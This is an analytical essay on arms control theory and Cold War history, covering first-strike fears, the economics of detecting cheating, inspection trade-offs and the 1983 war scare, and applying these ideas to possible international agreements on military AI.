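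Hedley Bull defined arms control as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2012). He applied this to the character, deployment and use of weapons as well as their number. Under this definition, an agreement can make both sides safer without removing any weapons. Bull had little patience with schemes for world disarmament, according to *Hedley Bull and His Contribution to International Relations* (1986).

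### The fear of being struck first

Schelling and Halperin thought the most dangerous feature of the strategic weapons of their day was the advantage they might give to whoever started a war. Suppose a state, Norra, faces a rival, Sund. Norra values peace at 0, a war in which it strikes first at −40, and a war in which Sund strikes first at −100. If p is the probability that Sund is about to attack, the expected value of waiting is −100p, so Norra does better to strike first when p is above 0.4.

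Fear can raise p above that point even when both sides would prefer peace. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied how a small initial chance of attack might grow as each side worries about the other's worries. For example, Norra might see a 10 per cent chance that Sund's leaders want war whatever happens, and a further 15 per cent chance that they would strike if they saw a 10 per cent risk of a Norran attack. Sund has the same doubts about Norra, so it does see that risk, and Norra's estimate of the chance that Sund will attack rises to 25 per cent. If there is another 20 per cent chance that Sund's leaders would strike at a 25 per cent risk, the estimate reaches 45 per cent and Norra attacks, although it never wanted a war and there was a 90 per cent chance that Sund didn't either.

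The solution is to make striking first nearly useless. If both sides can hide their missiles well enough that a first strike is worth −95 instead of −40, Norra should wait unless it is at least 95 per cent sure of being attacked. Nervous leaders in Sund can wait too, so each side's fear no longer increases the other's. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, concluded that rivals should help each other to make their retaliatory forces more secure, less prone to accidents and less dependent on firing quickly. His conclusion, like Jervis's later argument about missiles on submarines, favours weapons that can destroy cities but not other missiles.

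Schelling (1980) pointed out in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, that this reasoning can also favour more missiles over fewer, because the danger of surprise attack may reverse the usual case for low limits. Suppose Norra needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate effectively, and each missile Sund fires has an even chance of destroying one of Norra's. If a treaty allows each side 200, Sund can fire one at every Norran missile and leave about 100, barely enough. If it allows 400 and Sund again fires one at each, about 200 survive, twice as many as Norra needs.

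Jervis thought the early writers treated this danger as the most important without comparing it with others. Wars also start because an aggressor sees weakness, and a state that has promised to defend its allies may want its enemy to fear a first strike. Historians disagree about even the obvious example, the outbreak of war in 1914. The fear of surprise attack persists, though. Acton, McDonald and Vaddi warn that China's development of an early-warning system, which could let it launch its missiles before an incoming attack destroyed them, creates a danger that it will mistake an American missile test for an attack.

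### Secure retaliation and the use of AI

AI could revive the fear of a disarming first strike by making retaliatory forces easier to find. Drones might follow mobile missile launchers, and sensors in narrow seas might pick up passing submarines. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts this will be easy. An attacker would have to find every launcher at once and hit each one before it moved, and tracking submarines depends on batteries and underwater communications as well as algorithms.

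His main argument is that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less likely it is to use AI in its nuclear forces in ways that would let a crisis escalate at machine speed. Automation offers speed and endurance but makes errors harder to catch. A state that expects its weapons to survive has little use for the speed. It can risk doubting an alarm, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983 when a warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles. A state that fears losing everything in the first half-hour may decide that the risk is too great.

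Horowitz contrasts American commanders, who wanted a crew aboard the B-21 nuclear bomber, with Russia, which has talked of uncrewed bombers and a nuclear-armed underwater drone. He expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be tempted by such systems too. The argument is plausible, but the evidence is thin, and he calls it an empirical question that the coming years will help answer. Russia fits the argument poorly because its nuclear force is very large. Horowitz attributes its interest to weakness in conventional arms, not fear for its missiles. He also suggests that autocrats may like automation because they distrust their own officers, which would explain Russia and North Korea equally well. With only nine nuclear-armed states, these explanations are hard to test against each other.

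If he is right, a state that uses AI to hunt its rival's submarines gives the rival a reason to hand more nuclear decisions to machines. Both states would then have an interest in not threatening each other's retaliatory forces, as Schelling argued.

### How long cheating can stay hidden

States that share an interest in an agreement can still be tempted to cheat on it. Whether a state gains from cheating depends heavily on the detection lag, the time between the start of a violation and its discovery.

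Suppose a state gets c in each year that both sides comply, g in each year that it cheats unseen, and r in each year of the renewed arms race that follows discovery. It values a payoff next year at d times the same payoff now. Complying for ever is worth c/(1 − d). Cheating for T years and then racing for ever is worth g(1 − d^T)/(1 − d) + r·d^T/(1 − d). Multiplying both by (1 − d) shows that compliance pays when

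c ≥ g − (g − r)d^T.

With c = 3, r = 1 and d = 0.9, the longest tolerable lag depends on g as follows.

| Yearly payoff from unseen cheating (g) | Longest lag at which compliance still pays |
|---|---|
| 3 | Any |
| 5 | 6.6 years |
| 9 | 2.7 years |
| 21 | 1 year |
| 81 | About 3 months |

The lag is also shorter if the state cares less about the future. With d at 0.8, the lag for g = 5 falls from 6.6 years to 3.1. If the state expects to do better in a race than under the agreement, so that r is above c, it will break the agreement even if its rival would find out at once.

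Intentions enter the formula mainly through g, which is higher for a greedy state. Sund can't observe Norra's g, but it can design its monitoring for the highest value it considers plausible, which is much easier than finding out what Norra's leaders want. If Sund can discover violations within 2.7 years, Norra will comply whether its g is 5 or 9.

A cheat can keep profiting after being discovered, because the rival needs time to respond. American negotiators have therefore called verification adequate when it would reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and cancel the benefit. Suppose g is 9, so that Norra must not profit for more than 2.7 years. A battleship takes three years to build and is no use until it is finished, and Sund needs four years to build one in reply. Sund must then discover the violation within 3 + 2.7 − 4 = 1.7 years of the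 start of work. This was easy to do between the world wars. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) quotes British, French and American officials who all thought it nearly impossible to build a large warship in secret.

Inspectors can ignore small violations because they only need to catch "significant" ones. British officials knew that spies would miss a ship slightly over its permitted weight, but considered such an excess marginal. Which violations are significant also depends on the limit. Coe and Vaynman note that a ban on nuclear weapons needs closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred weapons, because a few hidden bombs matter far more when the other side has none.

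The time it takes to build a weapon offers much less protection with AI, because a government can copy or repurpose a trained model in hours. But a rival with similar models and chips might also respond quickly, so the standard could still be met. It is hardest to meet if a short lead brings a very large gain, as in the bottom row of the table.

### When inspection helps the enemy

Letting inspectors in is the obvious way to shorten the lag. Coe and Vaynman argue that if monitoring is good enough, states don't need to trust each other, even if one of them is aggressive. They argue that arms control is nevertheless rare because the inspection needed to catch cheating may also show the inspecting state how to attack.

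In their model one state may arm in secret while another monitors it. The state that arms loses the rewards of the agreement if its rival catches it, and also if its new weapons succeed and become known. Suppose Norra's secret programme costs 0.5 and has a 30 per cent chance of producing a weapon worth 35 to it before Sund can act. Cheating is then worth 0.3 × 35 − 0.5 = 10. Suppose also that Sund can make compliance worth at most 15, and has a probability q of catching a programme that hasn't yet produced a weapon. Norra expects to lose 15 × (0.3 + 0.7q) by cheating, so it complies if q is at least about 52 per cent. (This leaves out discounting.)

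Inspectors who can catch 52 per cent of such programmes will also see other things in Norra's bases. Suppose that at a detection rate of 70 per cent they would learn enough to make attacking better for Sund than keeping the agreement. Any rate between 52 and 70 per cent would then suit both sides. If attacking became the better choice at 40 per cent, no rate would work. The model never requires perfect monitoring, and if inspectors could learn only whether Norra was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation.

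Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq between the Gulf War and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman point out that the security office responsible for hiding the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors who questioned his guards and toured his palaces would have learned how to reach him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons, but on this account he was mostly protecting himself.

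Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in negotiations between the world wars and during the Cold War. The arms races they study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This makes the cases important but doesn't show how much of the spending better inspection could have prevented. Their model also assumes that each state knows what the other stands to gain, which rivals tend to dispute. And it leaves out false alarms, which Coe and Vaynman concede would make agreements harder to sustain, because a state might be punished when it hadn't cheated.

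The same trade-off would affect an agreement on AI. An inspector who could examine a model closely enough to tell what it was for might also learn how to copy or sabotage it. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a trusted third party could do the inspecting and report only whether a state was complying, if both sides believed that neither could infiltrate it. Better sensors would let states see more from outside, as satellites did in the Cold War. Open societies are easier to monitor without inspectors, so an agreement between the United States and China would probably require more new access to China than to the United States.

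### Dual-use technology

Nearly every weapon uses technology that also has civilian uses, yet states have managed to limit many weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains why they have limited some and not others by two properties of the technology. The first is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is how widely armies and businesses use it, because inspectors of a widely used technology will see many secrets unrelated to the agreement.

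| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Few obstacles: long-range missiles since about 1970 | Inspection is risky, but states can often watch from outside: warships, aircraft |
| Hard to tell military from civilian | Inspection is necessary, but states can tolerate it: nuclear fuel production | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, spacecraft since about 1970 |

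Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies and found almost no agreements in the dead zone. The exception, the ban on biological weapons, has serious verification problems. Talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s show why agreement in the dead zone is difficult. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could find no good way to prove that it wasn't one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections might pose an unacceptable risk of revealing secrets.

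A technology can also move from one cell to another. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. Ten years later its missiles sat in silos that looked nothing like a space centre, and the United States no longer insisted on inspections as a condition for limiting them.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. An AI system's purpose is hidden in its software, so an outsider would need access to its inner workings to tell a military use from a civilian one. Governments would fear what that access revealed, because the same methods are used in so many weapons and products. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges".

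This is too strong for the evidence. Only five technologies fall in the dead zone, and AI is not among the 24. Vaynman and Volpe also had good reason to leave out components, such as microprocessors, and means of production, since including them would have made their theory look more successful than it was. But their record therefore doesn't cover limits on AI chips, which are easier to count than algorithms. Nuclear technology offers some encouragement. Coe and Vaynman explain that the production of bomb fuel is easier to monitor than its assembly into a weapon, because the fuel comes from a few large, slow plants, while assembly is quick and easy to disguise. Large AI data centres are also conspicuous. But unlike a nuclear plant, which stands apart from the rest of the economy, a data centre may serve thousands of businesses that want to keep their secrets.

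Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments might do better to restrict what states do with AI than what they own. A rule against certain attacks would not require inspecting anyone's models, but nobody could detect a violation until the damage was done.

### Gray's objection

The strategist Colin Gray thought the theory was wrong about politics. In *House of Cards* (1992), he argued that states that might fight each other need limits but will never agree to any that matter, so arms control is available only to states on good terms, which have little use for it.

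The end of the Cold War gives him some support. Jervis observed that obstacles which had looked enormous under Brezhnev vanished under Gorbachev, and that the progress came more from change inside the Soviet Union than from new technology or clever proposals.

But Gray's argument works best at the two ends of the table of detection lags. A state whose g is 3 will comply without any monitoring, so it hardly needs an agreement. A state whose g is 81 will comply only if its rival can catch it within three months, which may be impossible. Monitoring that takes a year to catch a violation would restrain any state whose g is between 3 and 21, and the agreement makes a difference for nearly all of these states. Gray would have to show that real rivals never fall in this middle range, yet the superpowers signed limits on strategic missiles in 1972, long before Gorbachev. Jervis notes that even in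 the Second World War the two sides refrained throughout from using poison gas, though he adds that miscalculation may have helped.

Rivals can agree to a treaty for different reasons. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, so people who wanted disarmament, stability or a military advantage could support the same treaty. An agreement may also limit a rivalry without ending it. Wolfsthal, who worked on arms control in Barack Obama's White House, says the pacts between Washington and Moscow arguably kept the nuclear arms race from getting worse. This is hard to prove because nobody can observe the race that would have happened without them.

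Gray's paradox applies to some proposals for AI. Horowitz favours an agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, but he admits that states unsure of their ability to retaliate may be the least willing to sign. He expects these same states to take the greatest risks with automation.

### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, extend Gray's argument to AI. They maintain that China wants an agreement because it "intends to cheat", while American courts and officials would make American companies comply. They also argue that a general slowdown would help China catch up, since it is behind in advanced models and chips. They see nothing useful to inspect, because the same model can draft a legal brief and a fraudulent email, and they don't believe inspections or ceilings could work for processing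 time, model weights, engineers or electricity. (According to a note in the article, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this point.) They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, the tools for making them, cloud access and talent.

Their claim about China's intentions rests on China's trade record and the general behaviour of authoritarian states, which are reasons for suspicion but don't establish what China would do under a particular agreement. If they are right, an agreement without strong monitoring would be foolish. An agreement with strong monitoring might still work, since its purpose is to make compliance the better choice even for a state that would like to cheat. They also cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles, but other governments knew about those and failed to act, so better inspection would not have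 helped. In the formula, an unpunished violation is the same as an undiscovered one, and a state will then comply only if c is at least as large as g. Any agreement on AI would therefore need a response to violations that governments were prepared to carry out.

Dodge and Hochberg's argument about inspection is also in tension with their own proposal. To keep chips from China, the United States must know where chips are, who is renting them and which ones smugglers have diverted. Much of the same information would help to verify a limit on chips. They could reply that export controls don't need China's consent and do some good even when some chips get through, whereas a treaty requires confidence about how many chips a rival has in total. Both replies are fair, but the smuggling they describe is a problem for their policy as well as for a treaty. Their argument also doesn't rule out looser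 measures. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous weapons that would not limit anyone's technology, like the one the American and Soviet navies used to avoid misunderstandings at sea.

Their strongest argument is that the United States is ahead and may do better by racing. If racing is worth more to it than an agreement in every future year, inspection will not change that. But the lead may not last. Suppose an agreement is worth 3 a year, while racing is worth 5 a year during the lead and 1 a year once China has caught up. With d = 0.9 as before, racing is better only if the lead lasts more than 6.6 years. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that control over the main inputs to AI will last five to ten years, and think ten is achievable only with strict policies. On these illustrative payoffs, five years would favor an agreement and ten would favor racing. A government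 that expected to win outright before its lead ran out would race in either case.

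## How leaders judged their rivals, from the archives

Archives show that governments often drew different lessons from a rival's gestures than a rational government would in Kydd's model. In *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how leaders and intelligence agencies judged a rival's intentions in three cases: Britain's view of Nazi Germany in the 1930s, and the United States' view of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and again during Ronald Reagan's second term. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed former officials for a 2013 article on the same cases, *In the Eye of the Beholder*.

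She tested three explanations. Under the capabilities thesis, observers infer intentions from military strength, so a build-up looks hostile and a cut looks friendly. Under the behaviour thesis, they look at acts other than arming that involve sacrifice or risk, such as invading a country, withdrawing from one or signing a binding treaty. Her own explanation, the selective attention thesis, is that what people notice depends on their expectations and their jobs. Leaders trust vivid information, above all their impressions from meeting the other side's leaders. Intelligence agencies rely on what they are best at measuring, usually weapons.

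To tell these apart, Yarhi-Milo checked whether judgements changed when the relevant evidence changed, and whether officials gave that evidence as their reason.

| Case | What leaders mostly cited | What intelligence estimates mostly cited |
|---|---|---|
| Britain on Germany, 1934–39 | Germany's moves against its neighbours; Hitler's personal assurances | The pace of German rearmament |
| Carter's government on the Soviet Union, 1977–80 | Soviet interventions in Africa and Afghanistan | The growth of Soviet strategic forces |
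| Reagan's government on the Soviet Union, 1985–88 | Gorbachev's withdrawals and reforms; impressions from summits | Soviet weapons programmes and economic strain |

Civilian leaders did not treat the rival's arsenal as their main evidence of its long-term aims in any of the three cases. This is a problem for offensive realists, who expect leaders to assume the worst, and for theorists who recommend arms cuts as a signal of intentions. The intelligence agencies did reason from arsenals, but their reasoning was sometimes circular. American analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to forecast Soviet forces, then used the forecasts to infer Soviet intentions.

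The British evidence on this point is weaker, because political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job and the military chiefs had less reason to discuss it. All three cases also involve democracies judging dictatorships, because the records of dictatorships were too thin to use. Yarhi-Milo's study shows which evidence persuaded people, but it does not assess whether that evidence should have persuaded them or whether their judgements were correct.

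The Carter case shows how differently colleagues can read the same costly act. When Soviet and Cuban forces intervened in Ethiopia in 1978, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought the intervention was part of a larger Soviet plan, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were exploiting an opportunity. Carter leaned towards Vance's view until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The invasion changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else in his presidency, partly because he felt that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had betrayed the rapport they had established at a summit that June. Vance still thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive. A theory of costly signals can explain why Carter changed his mind, but it does not easily explain why Vance, who saw the same invasion, did not.

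### Chamberlain's confidence in Hitler

Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, met Adolf Hitler three times in September 1938. Hitler was demanding the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, and Chamberlain wanted to know whether Hitler would stop there. After the first meeting, Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face, but believed Hitler "could be relied upon when he had given his word". He told the Cabinet that he had gained some personal influence over Hitler.

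Some ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence of his intentions. Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, came to believe Hitler was dictating terms as if he had already won a war, and Chamberlain called this change of mind "a horrible blow". At Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland. After German troops marched into Prague in March 1939, Chamberlain told the Cabinet that nobody could rely on the Nazi leaders' assurances.

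Hitler would have called the Sudetenland his last demand whether or not he planned to take more, so hearing him say it should not have changed Chamberlain's estimate of his intentions. Meeting him in person made Chamberlain feel more certain but gave him no new information. It also gave Chamberlain a personal stake in having judged Hitler correctly, and he continued to prefer optimistic reports from his ambassador in Berlin to intelligence warnings of an attack in the west.

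Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior civil servant at the Foreign Office, was the official who saw the danger earliest. By mid-1934 he had concluded that Hitler meant to overturn the settlement in eastern Europe. He also relied heavily on words, including Hitler's writings and the daily stream of German speeches, broadcasts and teaching. Hitler addressed these to Germans he wanted to mobilise, so he had less reason to sound peaceful in them than in a private talk with a British prime minister. But Vansittart had distrusted Germany from the start, so he may have been right only because he always expected the worst.

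Counting weapons was no better a guide to a rival's intentions. In April 1938 the British chiefs of staff estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, and during the Sudeten crisis they still doubted that Germany wanted all of Czechoslovakia. They also advised that Britain could not defend Czechoslovakia. Chamberlain might therefore have made much the same concessions even if he had read Hitler correctly, though he would have had less reason to trust the peace that followed.

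### Thompson and what Khrushchev could accept

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Nikita Khrushchev sent President Kennedy a private letter offering to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade the island. The next day, a public message added the demand that the United States remove its own missiles from Turkey. Kennedy had to judge whether Khrushchev would still settle on the first terms, a narrower question than Chamberlain's, and he doubted it.

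Llewellyn Thompson, who had recently returned from five years as ambassador in Moscow and knew Khrushchev well, told President Kennedy that he disagreed. On the White House recordings of 27 October, Thompson argues that the important thing for Khrushchev was being able to say he had saved Cuba from invasion. Kennedy sent a reply along these lines, and Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw the missiles.

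Thompson knew that Khrushchev had to answer to colleagues and allies, and he worked out which retreat Khrushchev could present to them as a success. This empathy had little to do with sympathy, and it did not require knowing whether the Soviet Union was a security seeker or a greedy state, since either would want a way out of a confrontation that had become too dangerous. It is often easier to judge what a rival could accept in the short term than what it will want in ten years.

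Thompson's success is not clear-cut, because Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, also told the Soviet ambassador in private that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within months. Khrushchev therefore got more than the promise Thompson had recommended. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet records for *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), concluded that Khrushchev had decided to settle before he heard of this offer, which supports Thompson's judgment. But a month earlier, American intelligence had relied on its knowledge of Soviet habits and wrongly judged that Khrushchev was unlikely to put missiles in Cuba.

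### Gorbachev's concessions

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and for two years he gave up little in his proposals. At the end of 1985, Reagan still thought Gorbachev was pursuing traditional Soviet goals. In 1987 Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts in the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), and the following spring Soviet troops began leaving Afghanistan. He also proposed competitive elections, secret ballots and independent courts. At the Moscow summit in May 1988, Reagan said that his description of the Soviet Union as an "evil empire" belonged to another era.

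Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that Gorbachev is sincere, and that a sincere leader is three times as likely as a deceiver to take each of three steps: the treaty, the withdrawal and the political reforms. The odds of sincerity start at 1 to 9 and triple with each step, so the observer's belief should rise to 25, then 50, then 75 per cent. A hawk who started at 2 per cent would finish at about 36, less convinced than a dove but much more convinced than before.

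Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary until late 1987, did not change his mind at all. He wrote in 1990 that neither the treaty nor the withdrawal meant that the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive designs. He evidently thought a deceiver was just as likely to do these things. American intelligence estimates of the time gave a reason why a deceiver might, which was that the Soviet economy was in trouble and Gorbachev needed a rest from the arms race to compete better later. This objection is serious, because if economic need explains all three steps, they are closer to one piece of evidence than three, and tripling the odds for each one exaggerates what they prove. Competitive elections fit this explanation least well, because a regime that only wanted a rest had no need to put its own power at risk.

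Kydd treats the last years of the Cold War as his best case of reassurance by costly signals, whereas Rosato argues that Washington remained unsure of Soviet intentions. The records support Kydd on Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, who had changed their minds about the Soviet Union by mid-1988. They support Rosato on the intelligence agencies, which did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989. An estimate issued five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on western Europe. Brent Scowcroft, George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, said publicly in January 1989 that the Cold War was not over.

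The order of events matters more to their dispute than the head count. Reagan recalled that in the spring of 1987 his government still faced "a lot of uncertainty" about the Soviets. He signed the INF Treaty that December, months before he decided that their aims had changed. He could tolerate the doubt because the treaty carried little risk, as the Soviet Union was giving up more missiles than the United States. This supports Rosato's claim that confidence came late, if it came at all, but undermines his conclusion that great powers must compete when they lack it.

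Nicholas Wheeler, a British scholar of international relations, thinks costly signals only partly explain how leaders judge each other's intentions. In *Trusting Enemies* (2018) he argues that leaders who bond in person become able to read each other's signals accurately, and that Reagan and Gorbachev did so over their summits. Some of Yarhi-Milo's evidence supports this. Reagan repeatedly cited his liking for Gorbachev as a reason to believe him. He was also impressed when people whose names he had privately given Gorbachev began to get permission to leave the Soviet Union, although Moscow gave up very little by letting them go. Weinberger, who had far less contact with Soviet leaders, remained unpersuaded, but he had also started out more hostile.

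But Chamberlain had also believed he had a bond with Hitler. The plainest difference is that Gorbachev kept doing what he said he would do, and Reagan could check this without being a good judge of character. One of Wheeler's own cases shows another limit of personal trust. In February 1999 the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, travelled to Lahore to make peace with his Pakistani counterpart, Nawaz Sharif. Pakistani soldiers were already moving into Indian-held positions in the mountains near Kargil, and the two countries were fighting there by May. How much Sharif knew is still in dispute. If he knew little, Vajpayee may have judged Sharif's intentions correctly but misjudged what Pakistan would do.

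### Reading Washington from a checklist

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union tried to detect American intentions with a method that relied much less on personal impressions. Brezhnev and Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced the programme, called RYaN (a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack"), at a secret conference in May 1981. Soviet leaders feared that new American missiles due in West Germany in late 1983 could destroy their command centres before they had time to respond.

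A spy close to the president would have been the best source of warning of a US nuclear attack, but according to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War* (2014), neither the KGB nor its East German partner, the Stasi, had one. They looked instead for outward signs that the United States had decided to attack. The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) lists some sensible ones, such as bombers on patrol with nuclear weapons aboard. It also lists an unusual number of official cars parked at the White House, former presidents arriving in Washington, and officials suddenly leaving receptions and balls. The full catalogue had 292 indicators, and in 1986 the East Germans reported that they could cover 226 of them to some degree.

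A list of 226 indicators is bound to produce false alarms. If each indicator had a 1 per cent chance of appearing on an ordinary day for some innocent reason, independently of the others, at least one would appear on about nine days out of ten. The KGB needed to know which combinations mattered, but Benjamin Fischer, a former CIA officer, found no sign in the documents that it had ranked the indicators or set a number that would count as a warning.

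Even a well-designed threshold would have produced mostly false alarms, because surprise attacks are so rare. If a system caught 90 per cent of real preparations and gave a false alarm in only 1 per cent of peaceful weeks, and the chance of an attack in any week were 1 in 10,000, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. There had also never been a surprise nuclear attack from which the KGB could learn the signs. Fischer suspects that it relied on memories of the German invasion of 1941 and on how the Soviet bloc would prepare for war, which would explain why its officers were watching for the mass slaughter of cattle. Modern AI could sort the reports far faster, but it would have no more past attacks to learn from.

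The Soviets also had a computer model, which *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes from a declassified American report. The model used a database of 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, and it put Soviet power at only 45 per cent of American power by 1984. This seems to conflict with Fischer's finding that nobody weighted the indicators, most likely because there were two systems. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, had described a large model at the Soviet defence ministry for comparing the two sides' strength. The model did not directly measure American intentions, so a leader who already feared an attack could take 45 per cent as a sign that one was coming, while another could take it as a reason to negotiate.

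Gordievsky said that officers abroad had to report alarming signs even when they did not believe them, and that headquarters then grew more alarmed and asked for more such reports. Schaefer and colleagues found doubts near the top as well. Markus Wolf, the East German foreign intelligence chief, wrote that his service must constantly check whether a development really was a crisis. The reporting continued after the fear that prompted it had faded. In September 1987, a monthly report on signs of a sudden nuclear attack recorded NATO's plans to eliminate missiles.

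### How close Able Archer came to war

In early November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised the release of nuclear weapons. It came at a bad time, because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, the United States had invaded Grenada in October, and the new missiles were about to arrive. That autumn's exercises also had some unusual features. According to Jones and colleagues, 170 flights under radio silence had brought 19,000 American soldiers to Europe, and some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

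The Soviet Union put air units in East Germany and Poland on alert. A memorandum by Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, describes the alert. He learned during the exercise that fighter-bomber regiments in East Germany had orders to arm one squadron each and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. If the order applied throughout the force, it covered at least 108 aircraft. His commander asked whether to raise the actual alert level of American forces, and Perroots advised him to wait. He did not read until December that Soviet units had prepared for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. He later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known.

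American judgements of the episode changed sharply between 1984 and 1990. In two 1984 estimates, intelligence analysts dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda and concluded that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that reviews the agencies' work for the White House, conducted more than 75 interviews. It thought that the United States might have put relations on a "hair trigger", and that some Soviet forces had been preparing to pre-empt or respond to a NATO strike.

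Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, uses archives from the former Soviet bloc to reject the near-miss account. He found that RYaN was still a research project in November 1983, so it could hardly have persuaded anyone to fire first. Soviet-bloc observers knew that Able Archer took place every year. Andropov, the Soviet leader in November 1983, had told the head of the Stasi in 1981 that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He thought they wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without fighting. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, concludes from Miles's findings that even a thorough American inquiry can be wrong about Moscow if it relies mainly on American files.

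Separating the Soviet alert from the leadership's beliefs resolves part of the dispute. The evidence for the alert is good, but there is much less evidence that the leadership expected an attack. A CIA review noted that no other Soviet strategic forces joined the alert, which would be strange if the Politburo thought an attack was imminent. Gordievsky, the main witness for Soviet fear, knew nothing of the alert. Some analysts also suspected that Moscow had feigned anxiety to soften American policy. The State Department's *Editorial Note*, which reprints Perroots's memorandum, calls the cause of the Soviet reaction unclear. On the present evidence, Miles is probably right that nobody in Moscow was about to order a first strike. But the Soviet records of that week are far from complete, and if the United States had raised its own alert in response, nervous commanders could have misread it.

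### Seeing one's own side from outside

A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended it. He was showing what Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler, in *The Security Dilemma* (2008), call "security dilemma sensibility", the ability to see that a rival may be acting out of fear and that one's own actions may be causing it. The advisory board accused American intelligence of assuming the Soviets knew America would not attack, much the same mistake Acheson had made over China in 1950.

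Even after this insight, Reagan regarded Soviet aims as expansionist until 1987. That is consistent with Booth and Wheeler's idea, since a state can be both frightened and greedy. It is uncertain whether the insight changed his policy. Torigian, following Miles, thinks Reagan's belief in a Soviet war scare helped push him towards a steadier relationship with the Soviet Union. But Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser at the time, said Reagan had always planned to build up American strength in his first term and negotiate in his second, and was inclined to ignore Soviet fears whether they were real or fabricated.

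The board criticised the 1984 estimates for settling on one explanation and explaining away evidence that did not fit. It wanted analysts to set out rival explanations and compare the risks of being wrong about each. Under this rule, an analyst who saw only a 10 per cent chance that Soviet fear was genuine would still have had to report that possibility, because ignoring a frightened nuclear power could have enormous consequences.

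These episodes cannot show how often such qualities succeed. Historians return to Munich and Cuba because of how they ended, and nobody has collected the cases where a leader read his rival perceptively and it made no difference, or where a patient government waited and suffered for it. People who happened to be right also look wiser in hindsight. The board called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed". If the aircraft in East Germany had been the first wave of an attack, his decision would now be a standard example of negligence. The best defence of it relies only on what he knew then. Unless an attack was hours away, he could still recommend an alert the next day, but nobody could have called back a Soviet strike that an American alert had provoked.

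## The record of arms treaties

Most of the governments that negotiated the main nuclear treaties distrusted each other, so they looked for limits that each could check without knowing what the other wanted. Reagan, for example, signed the INF Treaty before he had made up his mind about Gorbachev. Checkable limits were easier to find for missiles, whose silos satellites can photograph, than for biological weapons, which can be made in the same kind of tank used to brew beer.

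| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | How long it held | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Their own instruments, from outside | Since 1963 | Still in force |
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Their own satellites | Five years, then informally | Expired; later agreements followed |
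| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences | Their own satellites | 30 years | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | All biological weapons | No inspections | Since 1975, with a huge Soviet violation | Still in force |
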